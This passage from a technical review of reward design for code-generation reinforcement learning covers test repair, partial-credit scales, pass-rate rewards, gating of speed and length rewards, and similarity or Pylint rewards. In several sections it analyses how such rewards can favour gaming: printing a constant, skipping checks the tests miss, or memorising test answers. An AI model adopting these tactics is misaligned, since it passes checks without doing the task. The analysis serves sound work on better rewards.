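Unclear instructions are much easier to detect than mismatched tests. Even when the agent had the reference fix, about 24 percent of the tasks it approved as having matching tests did not have them. The recall figures are consistent with a set of only 47 matching tasks, where changing one answer moves recall by about 2 points, so small differences between the versions are weak evidence that one is better.

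Filtering still helped in training. A Qwen-Turbo model trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about as well on SWE-bench Verified. The gain on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret because about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were faulty.

### Checking a new test

Filtering leaves fewer tasks for training, so developers also try to repair tests. They usually repair a lenient test suite by adding a test that a known wrong program fails. Before adding the test, they need to run it on both the reference solution and the wrong program.

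Rajan reports a case without this check, in which a language model wrote tests to block the wrong patches from the audit of SWE-bench Verified. The table breaks down the judging model's 61 positive verdicts that running the code could confirm or refute.

| Result on the reference fix | Result on the wrong patch | Effect of adding the test | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the wrong patch | 31 |
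| Passes | Passes | Does not block it | 16 |
| Fails | Either | Rejects a correct program | 14 |

In a run that checked each new test on the reference fix, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed (61.9 percent). Rajan examined six failing tests that the judge had approved in an earlier run and found an ordinary programming mistake in each, such as an import from the wrong place or a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding such a test to a task that accepts some wrong patches would make the task reject its own reference solution.

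The judge was even less reliable about whole tasks, because a task counts as repaired only if the new tests block every known wrong patch. Without the reference check, the judge reported that seven of eight lenient tasks had been repaired, but running the code confirmed only one. With the check, it reported five, and running the code confirmed two. The two runs can't be compared fairly, because a fault in Rajan's software gave the second run the wrong patches to block.

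Rajan's later repairs had to satisfy both conditions. They produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data and for all nine found in Open-SWE-Traces. For the remaining 34 in SWE-smith, the model wrote no test that passed on the reference fix and failed on the wrong one.

### When more tests reject more correct programs

A test that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct programs. Researchers can measure this on contest problems, because people have submitted many solutions to each one and the contest sites have marked them correct or incorrect.

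In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added tests to problems from the public collection CodeContests. A language model wrote small programs to generate the inputs, and the expected outputs came from human solutions. The researchers kept a batch of 15 inputs only if at least two human solutions gave the same outputs for all 15. They then ran the other human solutions on the new tests. The table shows the results before any further filtering.

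| Problem | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 32.91% → 0% | 100% → 98.28% | 0.67 → 0.98 |
| 77 | 20.28% → 3.00% | 100% → 80.52% | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| 97 | 27.59% → 0% | 100% → 48.00% | 0.72 → 0.48 |
| 67 | 5.26% → 0% | 100% → 11.76% | 0.95 → 0.12 |
| Average of 257 problems | 8.27% → 2.11% | 99.99% → 89.98% | 0.92 → 0.88 |

On these figures, the added tests removed about three quarters of the false positives, but they rejected so many correct programs that the average Youden index fell. However, "correct" here means that a program had passed the original tests, which were often lenient. On problem 77, the new tests rejected 30 of 154 such programs. Chambon and colleagues inspected the problem and concluded that the original tests had missed many of its subtleties, so some of the 30 probably contain bugs. If all of them do, the new index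 is at least 0.97 instead of 0.78.

The same drop can therefore come from incorrect programs or from faulty tests. On problem 103, the three rejected programs were wrong. On problem 97, some of the new inputs broke the rules of the problem, and on problem 67, the new inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time.

To separate these cases, Chambon and colleagues removed new tests on which more than 20 percent of the correct programs timed out, or more than 40 percent crashed or gave a different answer. They limited how many tests they removed from each problem, then discarded any problem that still lost more than a quarter of its correct programs or accepted more than 5 percent of its wrong ones. Problem 77 stayed within both limits. Stricter limits would have left mostly problems that the original tests already handled well, where a model would learn little from the added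 tests.

Chambon and colleagues trained three models with the extra correctness tests and compared them with the same models trained on the original tests. The extra tests raised pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.2 points on held-out problems from their own collection, but lowered it by 1.1 to 2.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of contest problems. The scoring on their own problems included tests generated in the same way as the extra ones, which may explain part of the gain.

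### Reducing both errors

Tests can accept fewer wrong programs without rejecting more correct ones. He et al. designed their procedure to avoid both errors and measured both on programs that models wrote for 1,253 contest problems. They checked which programs were correct by using official tests from one contest site and submitting programs to another. The table shows the results for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

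| Tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| HardTestGen, using only inputs that a model wrote directly | 42.4% | 92.3% |
| HardTestGen, using all inputs | 79.2% | 91.7% |

Adding harder inputs raised precision by 37 points and lowered recall by less than one point. The procedure has several safeguards against rejecting correct programs. For each problem, a model writes a program that discards any input that breaks the problem's rules. He and colleagues then run up to eight human-written solutions to compute the expected outputs, and use those outputs only if two solutions agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs. For the 25.4 percent of problems that allow more than one form of answer, the model also writes a program that compares answers by meaning instead of by exact text, so it accepts the division with ten decimal places.

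The harder inputs mainly catch slow programs. In one problem, the squares in a row of up to 100,000 have different heights, and the program must find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill. A slow solution tries every starting square. With random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the program finishes quickly and passes. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, the same program needs about five billion steps and runs out of time. A model produced this input when asked to think of flawed solutions and inputs that would make them fail.

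Even careful test construction fails on some problems. He et al. could not produce tests for 18 percent of the 32,500 problems they tried, and for 6.6 percent every supposed reference solution was wrong. On the hardest problems, 44 percent of the 7B model's accepted programs were still incorrect.

In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues use "slow positive" to mean a correct but inefficient program that passes the tests. They built a similar system to catch both slow positives and false positives. A model writes one program to generate test inputs and another to check that the inputs follow the problem's rules, and the reference solution supplies the outputs. Running every test on every rollout would take a lot of compute, so the system keeps a small set of tests that catches faulty solutions written by models of different sizes.

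With the best model, the generated tests caught 93 percent of the faulty solutions. This measure doesn't count correct solutions that the tests reject, so a suite that rejected every program would score 100 percent. The training results are more informative. Ye and colleagues report that training with the generated tests produced gains of 3 to 5 percent on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, about the same as training with human-written tests.

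He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, to compare the tests' effect on training. They scored both resulting models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

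The better tests gave a clear advantage at pass@10, but the differences at pass@1 were only about one or two problems. TACO's tests accepted more wrong programs and rejected more correct ones, so the comparison cannot show which error did more harm.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

Most repository tasks come with only one correct solution, the developers' fix, so nobody can count how many other correct patches the tests would reject. For SWE-bench Pro V2, engineers wrote a second solution to address this problem.

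The developers required the instructions to state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, though not how the reference fix achieves it. If the instructions omitted a tested behaviour, an engineer rewrote them. Another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The developers accepted the rewrite only if this solution passed the hidden tests. They did not loosen any test to match the instructions, because that would change what the benchmark measures.

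| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Insufficient tests | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

The developers repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66 percent. That share is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 30 percent, partly because it includes 223 tasks where the developers changed only the grading files, often to run fewer unrelated tests.

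The 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that two model-based audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. They judged that the audits had wrongly flagged 45 of them. At two hours per task, reviewing a training set of 800,000 tasks would take 1.6 million hours, so developers of such sets must rely mostly on automated checks.

Stating a hidden requirement can also give away part of the solution. Some tests checked how the developers happened to write their fix, and the instructions could not mention this without revealing the answer. The developers discarded those tasks.

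On the 642 remaining tasks, the reference fix always passes and an empty patch always fails. Each task is solved by at least one tested model, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of them, so overly strict tests now seem to reject very few correct solutions. These checks do not cover incomplete patches that pass the tests.

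## Partial credit and rewards that add several scores together

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of programs that all earn 0, so even perfect tests cannot improve a model that never passes them. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems with a binary reward. In 60 to 70 percent of groups, every program earned the same reward, so most of the computing time used to generate programs had no effect on the model.

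Developers therefore often give failing programs graded scores, so that GRPO has different rewards to compare. This introduces a new source of bias, because the scores rank failing programs against each other and can consistently favour the worse ones, even if every test is accurate.

### Scores for getting further

CodeRL, the early system by Le and colleagues, gave each program one of four scores depending on how far it got. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues used the same four scores in PPOCoder, the system they describe in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found these scores too sparse on their own and added others for resemblance to a reference solution.

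Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a finer scale. They had looked at how models fail on contest problems and found that about 60 percent of failures were wrong output and 25 percent were no output at all. A program that computes the right answer but never prints it needs one more line, yet a binary reward scores it the same as a syntax error. Their scale gives 0.6 for printing anything, and a program that passes k of T tests earns

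0.6 + 0.4 × k / T

The table applies both scales to some attempts at a single task.

| Program | CodeRL and PPOCoder | SecureCodeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | −1 | 0 |
| Uses the right method, but a misspelled variable crashes every run | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Prints the same wrong answer for every input | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passes half the tests | −0.3 | 0.8 |
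| Passes every test | +1 | 1 |

On both scales, a program that always prints 0 scores higher than one that is a single letter away from correct, because the scales measure how far a program gets before it fails, not how much of it needs to change.

A model can also print a constant on any task, so training can reinforce doing so. Suppose an honest attempt is correct with probability s and otherwise crashes. On the SecureCodeRL scale, its average reward is 0.2 + 0.8s, compared with 0.6 for printing a constant, so training favours the constant until s reaches 50 percent. On the CodeRL scale, the rewards are −0.6 + 1.6s and −0.3, so the threshold is about 19 percent. With a binary reward, honest attempts have the higher average whenever s is above zero. Printing a constant loses its advantage if failed attempts usually print something too, because those attempts then receive at least as much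 reward.

Le and colleagues subtract a baseline from each program's score. The baseline is the score of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If that program crashes, it scores −0.6, so a program that only outputs a constant and fails the tests, scoring −0.3, gets −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3. The update then makes the model more likely to write the constant program. Le and colleagues intended this, so that the model could explore imperfect programs that improve on its usual output.

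There is little evidence on how well the SecureCodeRL scale works. Sijwali and Saha tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 60 percent of them, up from 45 percent before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other trained versions wrote valid Python less often than the original model.

### A group in which the dead end wins

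The most common form of partial credit is the pass rate, the fraction of tests a program passes. It doesn't score crashes or printing separately, but it can still rank programs badly.

Li and colleagues, whose training setup served as an example at the start, describe a case from their experiments in which the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplies the entire grid together and divides by each number in turn. It passes 84 percent of the tests, then runs out of time on large grids because the product becomes enormous. Making it fast enough would require a different method. Another program in the group has a logical error and a lower pass rate, but is closer to a working solution.

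Here is a group of four with a program like that at the top. The other pass rates are invented for illustration.

| Program | Pass rate | Advantage from pass rate | Advantage from binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force that runs out of time | 0.84 | +1.55 | 0 |
| Wrong method that suits some inputs | 0.50 | +0.16 | 0 |
| Right method with a small bug | 0.30 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Misreads the task | 0.20 | −1.06 | 0 |

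The mean pass rate is 0.46 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so the brute-force program's normalized score is (0.84 − 0.46) / 0.245 = +1.55. Training makes both dead ends more likely and the nearly correct program less likely, whereas a binary reward would leave the model unchanged.

### Binary and pass-rate rewards compared

To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues trained three models with each reward and kept all other settings the same. They trained on 3,521 Python problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset and tested on 403 newer ones. They repeated the comparison for one model with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

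| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Pass@1 was about the same under both rewards, except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with the binary one. Pass@16 was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons. That is a difference of only seven to nine problems, too few for any single comparison to mean much, but partial credit did not help the models solve more problems in any of them. The models also solved mostly the same problems under both rewards. With GRPO, the DeepSeek model solved 216 of the 403 problems after both kinds of training and failed 164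 after both. It solved 15 only with the binary reward and 8 only with the pass-rate reward.

Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO, but much less with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one program in a group of four passes 2 percent of the tests and the others pass none, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed every test. RLOO gives it 0.02. GRPO therefore learns quickly from tiny differences between failures, whether or not those differences are meaningful.

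### Where the updates point

The pass-rate reward did provide more information, at least in the sense that 77.5 percent of groups with any difference in reward contained three or more distinct scores. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the updates moved the model towards correct programs.

They took an early version of the DeepSeek model and selected 392 tasks on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. For each task, a stronger model supplied a correct program. After one small update based on the 16 pass rates, the model's probability of writing that correct program barely changed on most tasks. When they added a rewritten copy of the correct program to the 16, the update made the original noticeably more likely under either reward.

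They also applied each program's update separately on 20 of the tasks. In many groups, some updates moved the model towards the correct solution and others moved it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

To explain this, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct one. It sorted the failures into promising attempts, which need only a small fix, and dead ends, which use a different algorithm, run too slowly, or rely on guesses that suit the tests. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had programs of both kinds. On 116 of those 318 (36.5 percent), the best dead end passed more tests than the best promising attempt. On 225 of the 392 tasks (57.4 percent), at least one dead end had a positive advantage while at least one promising attempt had a negative one.

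The first percentage is more reliable than the second. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven other combinations of judge and instructions, the first stayed between 28.8 and 37.4 percent, while the second dropped to between 21.5 and 41.9 percent. Both may be too high, because the judge saw only one correct solution per task and could label a different but valid method a dead end. On most tasks, the pass rate still ranked a promising attempt first or tied for first. But it is a weak guide to which programs are nearly correct, and the many smaller conflicts within a group weaken it further.

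Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the DeepSeek model with GRPO. Giving harder tests more weight gave a pass@1 of 40.4 percent and a pass@16 of 55.3 percent. Using the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the other 512 gave 40.6 and 57.8 percent, almost exactly the same as the binary reward alone. They did not tune the training settings separately for each reward. All the tasks were short contest-style problems, so the results may not carry over to agents that work on repositories.

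### Many easy tests, few hard ones

Wang and colleagues attribute some of the trouble to the number of easy tests. On 53 percent of the problems in TACO, more than 90 percent of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80 percent of the programs Qwen3-8B wrote before training passed each one. These tests make up most of the pass rate, so a program can raise its score more by passing a few extra easy tests than by solving the hard part of the problem.

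In the paper's example, 95 percent of programs pass each of the 100 easy tests, and 20 percent pass each of the 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | 90 easy, 0 hard | 50 easy, 5 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| More weight for harder tests | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| The same, divided by the number of similar tests | 0.135 | 0.41 |

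Extra weight for hard tests is not enough here, because the easy ones still win by number. This may be why the weighting that Li and colleagues tried did not help. Wang and colleagues give each test the weight

exp(−2ρ) / N

where ρ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test and N is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. Only then does the second program come out ahead. It is an assumption that the second program is the better one to learn from, since it also fails half of the easy tests.

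The experiments support the correction. Wang and colleagues let the model make up to four attempts at each problem and see the test results between attempts. The table shows the percentage of Codeforces contest problems it solved. Ordinary GRPO with a binary reward reached 31.6 percent.

| Partial credit | Alone | With a separate reward for passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.7 |
| Pass rate | 29.4 | 35.8 |
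| More weight for harder tests | 35.2 | 35.1 |
| The same, divided by the number of similar tests | 37.6 | 40.4 |

Using the pass rate alone as the reward did worse than the binary reward, in line with the results of Li and colleagues. The full method gained 8.8 points over ordinary GRPO, but about 3 of those points came from other changes, such as a bonus for needing fewer attempts. The gain was also largest on this benchmark. When the model had one attempt per problem, the average improvement across six benchmarks was 1.3 points.

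### Partial credit as a way to get started

The best case for partial credit comes from tasks the model cannot solve at all. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) made up a programming language for a puzzle game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every puzzle of one type, even with 128 attempts at each one.

Training with a binary reward made no progress. When the reward was the pass rate, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01 percent of its programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then switched a model trained on the pass rate to the binary reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1 percent of its programs passed. Its success rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent, including on new puzzles of the same type.

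The pass rate seems to have helped by making a first success possible. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 programs each, so if 0.1 percent of programs pass, about half of the steps include a passing program. The binary reward can reinforce that program, and a method that solves one of these puzzles works on the others.

Li and colleagues tried the same two stages and saw no benefit, probably because their models did not need help to get started. After training with the binary reward alone, the DeepSeek model solved 2,702 of its 3,521 training problems in at least one attempt. The two experiments suggest that partial credit is useful while a model almost never passes every test, and does little good afterwards.

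In principle, the pass rate also reduces the harm from overly strict tests. If one faulty test out of 50 rejects every correct program, a binary reward gives those programs 0, while the pass rate gives them 0.98. But the pass rate rewards a program that contains memorized answers to some of the tests, even if it fails all the others. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the developers of DeepCoder gave no partial credit for this reason. Their model earned a reward only if its program passed every sampled test within the time limit.

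### Adding other goals to correctness

Developers often want code that is fast, secure or short as well as correct. The simplest way to reward several qualities is to add up their scores, but an incorrect program can then make up the lost points by scoring well on another quality.

Suppose the reward for `largest` is half the pass rate plus half a speed score between 0 and 1. One program returns the first number in the list without reading the rest. It passes two of the three original tests, [3, 1, 2] and [7], and gets the full speed score, for a total of 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83. A correct program that sorts the whole list first gets a speed score of 0.2, for a lower total of 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.

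SecureCodeRL's reward can rank a wrong program above a correct but insecure one. The total is 0.6 times a score for function plus 0.4 times a score from a static checker that looks for risky code. A program that prints a wrong constant and contains nothing risky scores 0.6 for function and 1 for security, so it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. A correct program with a security score of 0 earns 0.60. There may be good reason to penalise the insecure program, but not so heavily that a useless one earns more.

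Giving speed a smaller weight can keep wrong programs from outranking correct ones, but on hard tasks the model would still learn to fail quickly. If passing every test is worth 1 and speed at most 0.1, the rewards in a group where every program fails differ only by speed. With speed scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the fastest failure an advantage of +1.73. A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

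The alternative is to count the other score only if the program passes, which researchers call gating or conditioning. All four failures then earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compared the two approaches on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. When they added the rewards together, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit. Training continued to favor length, the easier goal, until the weight dropped to 0.25.

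With GRPO, gating the length reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 2.1 to 29.2 percent. Accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks and stayed the same on the fourth, so with GRPO, gating helped only on the hardest problems.

Liu and colleagues also propose changing GRPO itself. In a group of two programs, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as 0 and 2, so a program that meets one goal can get the same advantage as a program that meets both. Their method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. With GDPO and the gated length reward, the model scored 57.7 percent on AIME, and 12.3 percent of its answers were too long.

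Their coding experiment measured the effect of adding a reward for not crashing. In the first run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 problems with two rewards, the pass rate and a gated length reward. The second run added a point for any program that compiled and ran without an error, even if its output was wrong. The table shows the results with GDPO.

| Benchmark | Programs that fail to compile or crash | Average share of tests passed |
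|---|---|---|
| APPS | 23.5% → 18.8% | 68.3% → 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 13.2% → 2.5% | 65.8% → 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 5.6% → 1.8% | 71.2% → 69.4% |
| TACO | 36.2% → 28.0% | 48.4% → 45.1% |

The model's programs crashed less often on every benchmark but passed slightly fewer tests. With ordinary GRPO, crashes also fell, and the share of tests passed rose on three of the four benchmarks, so the extra reward does not always reduce accuracy. But correctness improved little or not at all despite far fewer crashes, as one would expect if many programs that used to crash now ran and gave wrong answers.

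### Rewarding speed only after correctness

*RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward for fast code with gated stages. An answer scores −0.05 if the software cannot find any code in it, 0 if the code does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if its output is wrong. A program that passes every test scores at least 0.15, so it always scores higher than one that fails.

Above that minimum, the reward depends on speed relative to two existing programs for the same task, a simple baseline and an expert's version. The main score is the share of the gap between them that the new program closes:

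(baseline time − new time) / (baseline time − expert time)

The score is the fraction of the gap between the baseline's running time and the expert's that the new program closes, plus 0.16 for beating the baseline and another 0.10 for matching the expert. It cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's version 2 and the new program 4, the new program closes 6/8 of the gap and scores 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. Using a fraction of the gap makes tasks comparable even if one takes milliseconds and another takes minutes.

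Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six languages and tested it on 306 others. They compared their reward with one that scored only correctness and one that scored only running time.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline | Correct and at least as fast as the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% |
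| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% |

The gain in speed is clear. The RLPF model beat the baseline on 58 tasks where the correctness-only model had not, and failed to beat it on 13 where the correctness-only model had. Among correct programs, the share that failed to beat the baseline fell from 36.6 to 15.0 percent.

The gain in correctness is less certain. RLPF solved 34 tasks that the correctness-only model did not, but failed 20 that the correctness-only model solved. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, and some of the results are hard to explain by the reward alone. Removing only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered the share of correct programs to 39.9 percent, close to the 39.5 percent that resulted from removing the scores for failed programs. Chance differences between runs may therefore be large. On problems from another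 benchmark that both the trained model and the original model solved, the trained model's programs were only 3.9 percent faster.

Gating guarantees that a correct program earns more than a wrong one, but the correct program can still get a negative advantage. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, one matches the expert and earns 1.26, another is correct but slow and earns 0.15, and six give wrong output and earn 0.10 each. The mean is 0.25, so the advantages are +2.64 for the fast program, −0.27 for the slow one and −0.40 for each wrong one. The update makes the slow program less likely even though it is correct. Under a binary reward, its advantage would be +1.73. This may be one reason RLPF failed some tasks that the correctness-only model solved.

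A speed reward also makes lenient tests more harmful. Leaving out work that no test checks is often the easiest way to make a program faster. Suppose three programs in a group of four are correct and close half the gap to the expert, earning 0.66 each. The fourth skips a necessary check that the tests do not cover, closes 90 percent of the gap and earns 1.06. All four pass, so a binary reward would cause no update. The speed reward gives the wrong program an advantage of +1.73 and each correct one −0.58.

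## Rewards that read the code instead of running it

Running a program on tests is not always possible. A project may have no tests for the relevant behaviour, or it may no longer install. Tests may also take too long to run on every rollout, and if no rollout passes them, the model learns nothing from a binary reward.

Developers then turn to similarity rewards, static checks or judging models, which can score a program from its text. These scores take little compute, and many differ between almost any two programs. But they depend on features that wrong programs can share with correct ones, so they consistently over-reward wrong programs that have those features. Masud and colleagues therefore advise developers who use a substitute for tests to check that it tracks success on the task.

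### Similarity to a reference solution

Suppose the reference solution for `largest` is `return max(xs)`, which has five tokens: `return`, `max`, `(`, `xs` and `)`. A common measure of similarity is 2M / T, where M is the number of matching tokens and T is the total number of tokens in both programs.

| Program | Tokens | Matching tokens | Similarity | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return min(xs)` | 5 | 4 | 8/10 = 0.80 | No |
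| `return sorted(xs)[-1]` | 9 | 4 | 8/14 = 0.57 | Yes |

The wrong program returns the smallest number but differs from the reference by one word. The correct one sorts the list and takes the last item. When these two programs form a group, GRPO gives the wrong program an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1.

Comparing structure instead of words does not solve this. For PPOCoder, Shojaee and colleagues added two structural scores to the reward. One uses the syntax tree, which shows how a program's expressions and statements are nested. The other uses the data flow, which records which variables each variable gets its value from.

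syntax score = matching sub-trees / sub-trees in the reference

data-flow score = matching links / links in the reference

Both scores divide by the reference's total only, so extra code doesn't lower them. PPOCoder also adds them to the test result, which is +1 for passing every test and −0.3 for failing any. A wrong program that matches 90 percent of the reference on both scores therefore gets −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5, while a correct program that matches only 20 percent gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4.

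A structural score can fail to distinguish `min` from `max`. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a similarity reward that weights structure at 70 percent and wording at 30 percent. The structural part counts the kinds of node in the syntax tree and how they connect, but ignores names. If the reference is `return max(xs)`, then `return min(xs)` has the same structure and earns at least 0.70.

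### Learning from pull requests without running them

Despite this bias, a similarity reward can train a useful model. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected about 11 million merged pull requests and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on a selection that fixed reported bugs. The model received the issue and the relevant files and wrote a patch. The reward was −1 if the patch had the wrong format, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for how similar the patch was to the developers' own.

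Training lasted 1,600 steps with 512 patches each, or 819,200 patches. At one minute per patch, testing them would have taken about 570 days of machine time. The researchers would also have had to get every project running first.

The next table shows results on SWE-bench Verified when each model received the files that needed changing and wrote one patch per issue. The middle row shows a version of the same model trained to imitate synthetic solutions based on the same pull requests.

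| Model | Patches in the right format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model comes from using the right format. The comparison with imitation is more informative, because both trained models almost always used the right format and the one trained with the similarity reward still scored 5.2 points higher.

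The paper's headline result, 41.0 percent, relied on running code. The model wrote 500 patches for each issue, and the software chose one partly by running tests that the model had also written. With 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6 percent.

The reward probably worked because a patch has to change the right lines in the right way to resemble the developers' patch closely. More similar patches may therefore be correct more often, even if an incorrect patch scores higher than a correct one on some tasks. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact copies of the developers' patch, instead of giving credit for partial similarity, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training and the model learned less.

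They acknowledge that the similarity reward may discourage the model from exploring different fixes that work equally well. It also keeps changing the model even when all sixteen patches in a group work, because it still favours the ones that look most like the developers' own. A test-based reward would cause no update in that case.

The training data can introduce a similar bias. In early experiments, each prompt contained only the files that the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. Wei and colleagues corrected this by adding relevant files that needed no changes.

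### Syntax and static checks

Some rewards need no reference solution. The simplest is a syntax check, which accepts any program a parser can read. A compiler often checks a little more, such as whether the types match.

A model can satisfy such a check without getting closer to the right answer. In one of the PPOCoder experiments, the model had to write the missing last 25 tokens of Python functions. There were no tests, so the reward combined a compiler check with the structural scores. Training raised the share of completions that compiled from 52.1 to 97.7 percent, while the share identical to the original code stayed at 42.6 percent. A completion can be correct without being identical, but these results give no evidence that correctness improved.

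Static checkers look for a wider range of problems, such as undefined names, unused variables and code that can never run. Pylint, the Python checker, also reports breaches of style. By default, it scores a program out of 10 with the formula

10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other complaints) / statements

and raises any negative result to 0. Because the formula divides by the number of statements, each complaint costs a short program more than a long one.

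Suppose a correct version of `largest` consists of a function heading and the line `return max(numbers)`. Under the default rules, Pylint reports missing documentation twice, which brings the score down to 0 because the program has only two statements. The faulty loop from the start of this report has the same missing documentation but six statements, so it gets at least half the maximum score. Pylint cannot detect that starting from 0 is wrong for negative numbers.

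### Five rewards compared

Ouyang and colleagues compared these rewards on two diffusion language models. Most language models write a program from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds. The researchers used training problems that an existing model had rarely solved, with ten programs per problem. In the evaluation, they counted a task as solved only if all three sampled programs passed every test.

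| Reward used in training | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 53.9% | 14.9% | 69.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer contains code | 65.2% | 14.0% | 68.3% | 8.1% |
| Valid syntax | 52.0% | 7.3% | 67.5% | 7.7% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 15.5% | 70.9% | 4.0% |
| Similarity to a reference | 65.7% | 13.8% | 70.3% | 7.5% |

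Training DiffuCoder with the Pylint reward gave a HumanEval score 13.2 points higher than training it with the test-based reward. On the harder LiveCodeBench problems, the lead was only 0.6 points. The syntax reward roughly halved the LiveCodeBench score, probably because a program can have valid syntax and still do the wrong thing.

Little of the large gain on HumanEval can be due to the problems Pylint detects, because rewarding any answer that contained code, whatever the code did, gave almost the same score. The results also differ between Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder. On LiveCodeBench, the syntax reward more than doubled Dream-Coder's score compared with the test-based reward, while the Pylint reward barely changed it. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

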